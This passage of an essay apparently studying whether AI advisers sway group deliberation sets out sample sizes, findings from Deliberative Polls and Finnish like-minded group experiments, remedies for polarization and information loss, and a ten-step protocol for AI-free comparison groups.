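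The mirror-image test needs more groups because it has four kinds, with and without an adviser on each side of the question. With *n* groups of each kind, the standard error of both *t* and (*r* − 1)·*p* is 0.5/√*n*. About 22 groups of each kind, or 88 in total, would usually be enough to detect the change in polarization of −0.3 in the worked example. Detecting the push of 0.1 points would take about 197 groups of each kind, or more than 4,700 participants with six people in a group. Small biases are therefore likely to go unnoticed, and they may matter if the same adviser works with thousands of groups.

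The estimate of *r* is less reliable than either of these figures because it is calculated by dividing by *p*. If AI-free groups barely polarize, a tiny error in *p* can change *r* from 0.5 to 3. In that case it's better to report (*r* − 1)·*p* instead of *r*.

One way to save on groups is to have each group deliberate both with and without AI, as Parisi and colleagues did. This removes differences between groups that stay the same from one round to the next. They calculated the number of groups as

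*G* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the smallest effect they wanted to detect, divided by the standard deviation of the differences within groups. The values of *z* depend on how much risk of a false alarm or a missed effect the researchers will accept. For their larger study they chose *d* = 0.19, and with their values of *z* (about 2.24 and 0.84) the formula gives 264 groups. Only 225 finished, so the study had about a 73% chance of detecting an effect of that size, compared with the 80% they had planned for.

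The drawback is that a group that has just worked with an AI facilitator may copy its habits in the next round, so the AI may still influence its "AI-free" discussion. Randomizing the order spreads this carryover evenly but doesn't remove it, and the carryover will tend to make the gap look smaller than it is. The problem would be worse on a moral question, because the group can't forget the adviser's arguments.

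Dividing people unevenly between the arms also makes the comparison less precise. Zhu and colleagues put 469 people in conditions with a chatbot and only 58 in conditions without one, because they mainly wanted to compare kinds of chatbot conversation. Their comparison between AI and no AI, with 527 people, was about as precise as one with 206 people split evenly.

A researcher with 100 groups could run two arms of 50 and usually detect a gap of 0.28, or run five arms of 20 and usually detect only gaps of about 0.44 or more. If the adviser mainly supplies facts, the most useful third arm is probably one that gets the same facts on paper. If it mainly chairs the discussion, an arm with a human chair would be more informative.

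## How should AI-free deliberation be run so that its own faults matter less?

The comparisons in the last section take the AI-free groups' shift as given. Organisers can also try to reduce the part of that shift caused by error, to make the AI-free groups a better standard. Psychologists and political scientists have tested remedies for polarization, cascades and members' failure to share facts, nearly always in groups that didn't use AI.

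### Deliberative Polls

The best-documented remedy for polarization is Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988. The organisers survey a random sample of the population, send people a briefing that sets out both sides, and pay them to meet, usually for a weekend. They assign people at random to small groups, each with a moderator who intervenes little. Between discussions, all the groups gather to hear experts who disagree answer questions the groups have agreed on. Moderators discourage votes and shows of hands, and no group has to reach a decision. At the end, each person answers the original survey questions again in private.

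Fishkin and several colleagues pooled 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and examined 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. For each case they calculated

polarization = *S* × (average after − average before),

where *S* is 1 for a group that started above 0.5 and −1 for a group that started below it. Groups polarized in only 45% of cases. The average was −0.022, a slight move towards the middle, worth about an eighth of a point on the seven-point scale of the settlement example. People did change their minds, since the typical participant moved by 0.203, which is more than a point on that scale.

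Fishkin and his colleagues treat these figures as a sign of quality. They reason that groups would polarize well over half the time if members mostly wanted one another's approval, whereas members who weigh arguments should move towards an extreme about as often as away from it. But groups given a slanted briefing would also pass this test. Suppose five groups lean towards sending the ships and five lean against, and the briefing pushes all ten half a point towards leaving. Five groups then polarize, five moderate, and the average polarization is zero.

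In *The law of group polarization revisited*, Young Jee Kim (2026) classified the arguments in transcripts of an online deliberation among young American adults. Fewer than half of 453 combinations of group and issue polarized, and a group's initial make-up predicted neither a lopsided pool of arguments nor polarization. These results are reassuring about the format, but they are a weak test of the arguments account. If organisers assign people to groups at random, few groups will be very one-sided, so make-up will vary little and any effect it has will be hard to detect.

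America in One Room was a Deliberative Poll on the issues in the coming presidential election. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13, while 844 others only answered the questionnaires. Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 of the proposals, with many people at the very ends of the scale. According to Political Science Now's *Partisan Polarization Is Alive and Well, but Is It Insurmountable?*, Fishkin and his co-authors found that people became less likely to hold extreme preferences.

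Their definition of depolarization is generous, though, because it includes any proposal on which both parties end up on the same side. If Republicans moved from 4 to 6 on the ten-point scale and Democrats from 7 to 10, the gap between the parties would grow and the proposal would still count. Every group also contained a mixture of opinions, so we can't tell from America in One Room what the format does for people who already agree with each other.

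### Like-minded groups with rules

Two experiments in Finland can help answer this question. In one, researchers surveyed a random sample of adults around Turku about immigration in spring 2012, using 14 questions that gave each person a score from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most permissive). They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned the rest to like-minded groups, mixed groups with four people from each side, or a control group that only filled in questionnaires. The 207 people who came talked for about four hours, with trained moderators and written rules about respecting others and giving reasons.

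| Starting view | Like-minded groups | Mixed groups | Questionnaires only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against immigration | +0.67 | +1.8 | +0.49 |
| For immigration | slightly up | no clear change | −0.51 |

Opponents of immigration became more permissive even when they talked only to one another, the opposite of polarization. The researchers concluded that rules and moderators can counteract polarization in like-minded groups.

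The last column makes the result less striking, because people who only answered questionnaires also drifted towards the middle, by about half a point on each side. Some of this is probably regression to the mean. If you pick people because they gave strong answers, some of them will have answered more strongly than usual, and they will give milder answers next time whatever happens in between. Compared with these controls, the like-minded opponents moderated by only 0.18 points, and the like-minded supporters became more than half a point more extreme, so the supporters probably did polarize a little. *Beyond Polarization (2026)*, which compares large online Deliberative Polls with people who only took surveys, also found that the survey-takers' opinions converged. An AI-free group therefore needs its own control group of people who answer twice without deliberating.

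The second experiment, reported by Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) in *Samtal om svenskan*, took place in 2014. It had 187 Finnish speakers discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland for two hours with people who shared their view. Everyone received the same neutral information. Half the groups had discussion rules and a moderator who enforced them, while the others talked freely in front of a silent observer. Scores again ran from 0 to 14, with higher scores more favourable to Swedish.

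| Starting view | Shift with rules and moderator | Shift in free discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Against Swedish | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| For Swedish | −0.03 | +0.37 |

Free discussion made both camps more extreme, and the rules prevented this. Averaged over both camps, people in free discussion moved 0.31 points further in the direction they already leaned, while people in discussion with rules moved 0.16 points back towards the middle. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund, 2019) describes the same pattern, apparently from the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

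The difference of 0.47 points equals about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Lindell and colleagues used one-tailed tests and treated people as independent although they had talked in only about 30 groups, so the result is less certain than their p-value of 0.01 implies. They also tested the rules and the moderator together, so they can't say which mattered. If these people regressed to the mean by half a point, as the immigration controls did, even the groups with rules polarized by about 0.3 points compared with not talking at all. I think the two experiments together suggest that rules reduce polarization among like-minded people, but that "prevent" is too strong.

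The Colorado groups, which polarized clearly, differed from the Deliberative Polls in several ways at once. Their members were like-minded, had no balanced briefing or moderator, and had to try to agree on a group answer. The Swedish-language experiment helps separate the effects of these differences, because its free-discussion groups polarized even though they had neutral information and no joint decision to make. Balanced facts and private answers are therefore not enough to prevent polarization among like-minded people.

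Mixing people with opposing views helps limit polarization, even without much structure. De Kleer's *Echo Chambers Polarize* summarises an experiment by Sara Hobolt, Katharina Lawall and James Tilley in which strangers discussed politics over Zoom for 30 minutes. Those who talked only to their own side became more polarized than those who talked to the other side. The effect of discussion also depends on the question. *Deliberation in group decisions* describes groups dividing money between themselves and others, where discussion made people more moderate whether or not they were like-minded. Perhaps selfish people already know the case for fairness and find it hard to argue against aloud.

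### Getting the facts out

Disagreement is the best-supported remedy for overlooked facts. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose between four job candidates. Groups whose members all arrived preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did better even if nobody favoured the right candidate, and better still if somebody did. The groups that disagreed discussed the candidates more intensively, which accounted for most of the benefit. Stasser and Titus had seen no such gain from split preferences, so disagreement doesn't always help. It also seems to work better when it is real. In a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues, groups with genuine dissenters searched for information more evenly than groups in which someone played devil's advocate.

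Organisers can also tell each group which members know about which subjects. In 1995 Garold Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum had groups of three solve a murder mystery. When the groups knew which member had extra clues about which suspect, they discussed more of the clues that only one person held and identified the culprit more often. In the settlement groups, organisers could say at the start that one member grew up in a remote outpost and another has designed farms.

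Members should also list what they know before anyone states a preference. Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt reported in 2010 that people who learned the others' preferences at the outset paid less attention to the facts that followed and made worse decisions. In the earlier example of options A and B, the group could expect to hear slightly fewer merits of A, the better option, than of B. If written lists raise the chance that a person mentions a given fact from 30% to 80%, the group can expect to hear 4.8 merits of A and 3.0 of B.

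The evidence is less encouraging on the remaining problem, that members hear a fact and discount it. In the sporting event experiment, a message urging members to share what they knew led them to share slightly more facts but not to make better choices. Andrea Hollingshead had more success in 1996 by asking groups to rank all the options instead of picking one, which makes them discuss options they would otherwise dismiss.

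### Keeping early speakers from deciding

A private ballot before anyone speaks keeps the first speaker from influencing members' initial judgments. If the members then reveal their ballots simultaneously, each verdict reflects one person's own evidence. In the farm example, this would prevent most of the errors of a large group but hardly any of those of a group of five. The ballot also records feelings that a member can't defend in words and might otherwise abandon before anyone knew about them.

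Revealing the ballots can polarize people merely by showing them where others stand. Deliberative Polls avoid this by keeping answers private throughout. Private answers are probably better for questions of value, while simultaneous disclosure suits questions of fact.

The Delphi method goes further by removing the conversation. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Members answer anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. As Lorenz's students demonstrated, convergence doesn't show that the answers got better, but other evidence shows that they often do. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the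 comparisons and found that Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Most of these studies used questions with a right answer, so they provide little evidence about moral questions, where people may need to hear each other out.

A cheaper protection is to run several small groups and combine their answers. Suppose 45 people each have a test of the farm that is right two times in three, and they state only their verdicts, one after another. In a single group of 45, the last speaker is wrong 20% of the time. If the organisers instead split them into nine groups of five and take the majority of the nine conclusions, the result is wrong about 3% of the time. Each small group is slightly less reliable than the large one, but early mistakes in one group can't influence the others.

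A 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues found something similar with a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. People first worked alone to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then discussed some of them in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers, though combining answers doesn't help with a mistake that all the groups share.

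### Letting a minority meet first

Random seating tends to scatter a small minority. If 10 of 60 participants grew up in outposts and the organisers form ten groups of six, many groups will have a single such member, who may say little for the same reasons as the lone women in majority-rule groups. It is somewhat reassuring that groups in the Deliberative Polls moved towards the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members in only 45% to 48% of cases. But those categories cover about half the participants, so we can't infer from these figures what happens to a lone member of a group of six.

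Organisers could apply Mansbridge's idea by letting the minority meet alone first and then join the mixed groups, preferably in pairs. Its members might polarize in that first meeting and arrive with fixed positions, though the Swedish-language experiment suggests that a moderator and rules would keep this effect small. None of the experiments above tried the whole sequence, so organisers should record positions after each stage to see whether the first meeting made anyone's position more fixed. They could also circulate the minority's written arguments to every group, including groups with no minority members.

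### Organisers can steer too

All these remedies give power to the people who run them. Whoever chooses the question, writes the briefing, picks the experts or trains the moderators could sway the AI-free groups, just as an AI adviser might sway the assisted ones.

The immigration experiment shows why this is a serious worry. Compared with people who only answered questionnaires, like-minded opponents ended up 0.18 points more permissive and like-minded supporters at least 0.5 points more. By the mirror-image test from the last section, that is a fixed push of about a third of a point towards permissiveness. The organisers' briefing left out politically controversial subjects, including statistics on crime and unemployment. The discussions were held on a university campus, where some people may have felt that tolerance was the expected answer. The most hostile opponents also tended not to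 turn up.

There is evidence on the other side. Most of the movement occurred among the opponents, and those who learned more from the briefing didn't change their opinions significantly more than the rest. Opponents in like-minded groups kept becoming more permissive during the three weeks after the event, which you wouldn't expect if they had only been polite. In some Deliberative Polls, part of the sample received the briefing without the discussion, and their opinions changed little or not at all. The push may simply have come from better arguments.

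The Swedish-language experiment gives a cleaner test of moderators, because groups on both sides talked with and without them. Rules and a moderator made a difference of +0.57 among opponents of Swedish and −0.40 among supporters. These average +0.09 out of 14 points, so the moderators hardly favoured either side.

Lindell and colleagues say that in a like-minded group the moderator should encourage members to examine their own arguments critically and to consider that people outside the group hold other views, which may also be justified. That is good advice for most groups, but it could hold back a group that is right, as an adviser that pulls everyone to the middle could. A moderator who asks for reasons, without suggesting that the other side has good ones, is less likely to hold such a group back.

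One advantage of human moderators over a single AI adviser is that there can be many of them. If organisers assign 20 moderators to groups at random, a biased one affects only a few groups, and the analyst can check whether groups with the same moderator ended up with unusually similar views. The briefing deserves the most scrutiny because every group reads the same document. The simplest safeguard is to have people who disagree write it together.

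### What structure and hidden AI use do to the comparison

A group with a moderator, a briefing and a list of rules shows what people would conclude if they talked under good conditions, not how they reason unaided. Ordinary political conversation is mostly between people who already agree and know little about the subject. Its conclusions are the more useful standard for judging whether an adviser steered anyone, but organisers shouldn't present them as what humanity would have concluded without AI.

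The AI-free and AI-assisted groups also have to follow the same structure. If only the AI-free groups write lists before they talk, the gap between the two will include the effect of the lists.

AI can also influence the AI-free groups unnoticed. If an organiser asks a chatbot to draft the briefing and both kinds of group read it, the briefing's slant cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. The comparison would then miss that steering, however strong it was.

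Members of AI-free groups may also consult an AI privately. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of the online workers they had paid to summarise texts had used a language model to do it. If an AI adviser shifts groups by 0.4 points, 30% of the members of AI-free groups have already talked to it at home, and its influence is proportional to the number of members it reaches, the gap between AI-assisted and AI-free groups falls to 0.28 points. The researcher then needs 50 groups of each kind to detect the gap instead of 25. Meeting in person and collecting phones prevents private use during an afternoon's deliberation, but not over a weekend, and it doesn't undo the influence of AI on opinions members formed in the previous year.

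### A protocol

For the settlement question, an AI-free trial with 50 groups of six might run like this:

1. Draw 400 people by lottery and pay them to take part. Each marks a private position before seeing any material. Then choose 100 at random to stay at home and mark it again later, because their drift shows how much the answers change without any discussion.
2. Have two teams, one for sending the ships and one against, write the briefing together without AI. Each lists what it wanted to include and the other refused, and the organisers publish both lists. A reader can then see what every group was missing.
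3. Seat people at random within two limits. Each group has members from both camps, since like-minded groups drift and real disagreement brings out facts. Nobody is the only member from an outpost, if there are enough such people to avoid it.
4. Let the outpost members meet the day before with a moderator and write down their arguments for all the groups, because they may not raise them in mixed company.
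5. Ask everyone not to discuss the question with an AI from the day they are invited, and collect phones during the sessions. Afterwards, ask anonymously who did so anyway. People will admit more if it costs them nothing, and the analyst needs the figure more than the organisers need compliance.
6. Begin each discussion with ten minutes of silent writing. Members then read out one consideration each in turn, and the moderator writes each on a board once, however many people mention it. Nobody states a position until the lists are finished, so early speakers can't set the direction and repetition counts for less.
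7. Assign moderators at random from a large pool. They call on quiet members and ask whether two people are relying on the same source, but they don't sum up where the group stands, which would work like a show of hands.
8. Ask for no group verdict, because having to agree pulls dissenters towards the majority. Members mark their positions privately at the end, with their main reason, and again three weeks later, when any wish to please the group should have faded.
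9. Report the average and the spread across all 50 groups. A single group's conclusion may owe too much to who was in it.
10. Take the AI-assisted groups through the same steps and change only the job that the AI is there to do. If it chairs the discussion, it replaces the moderator and follows the same instructions. If it advises, the moderator stays.
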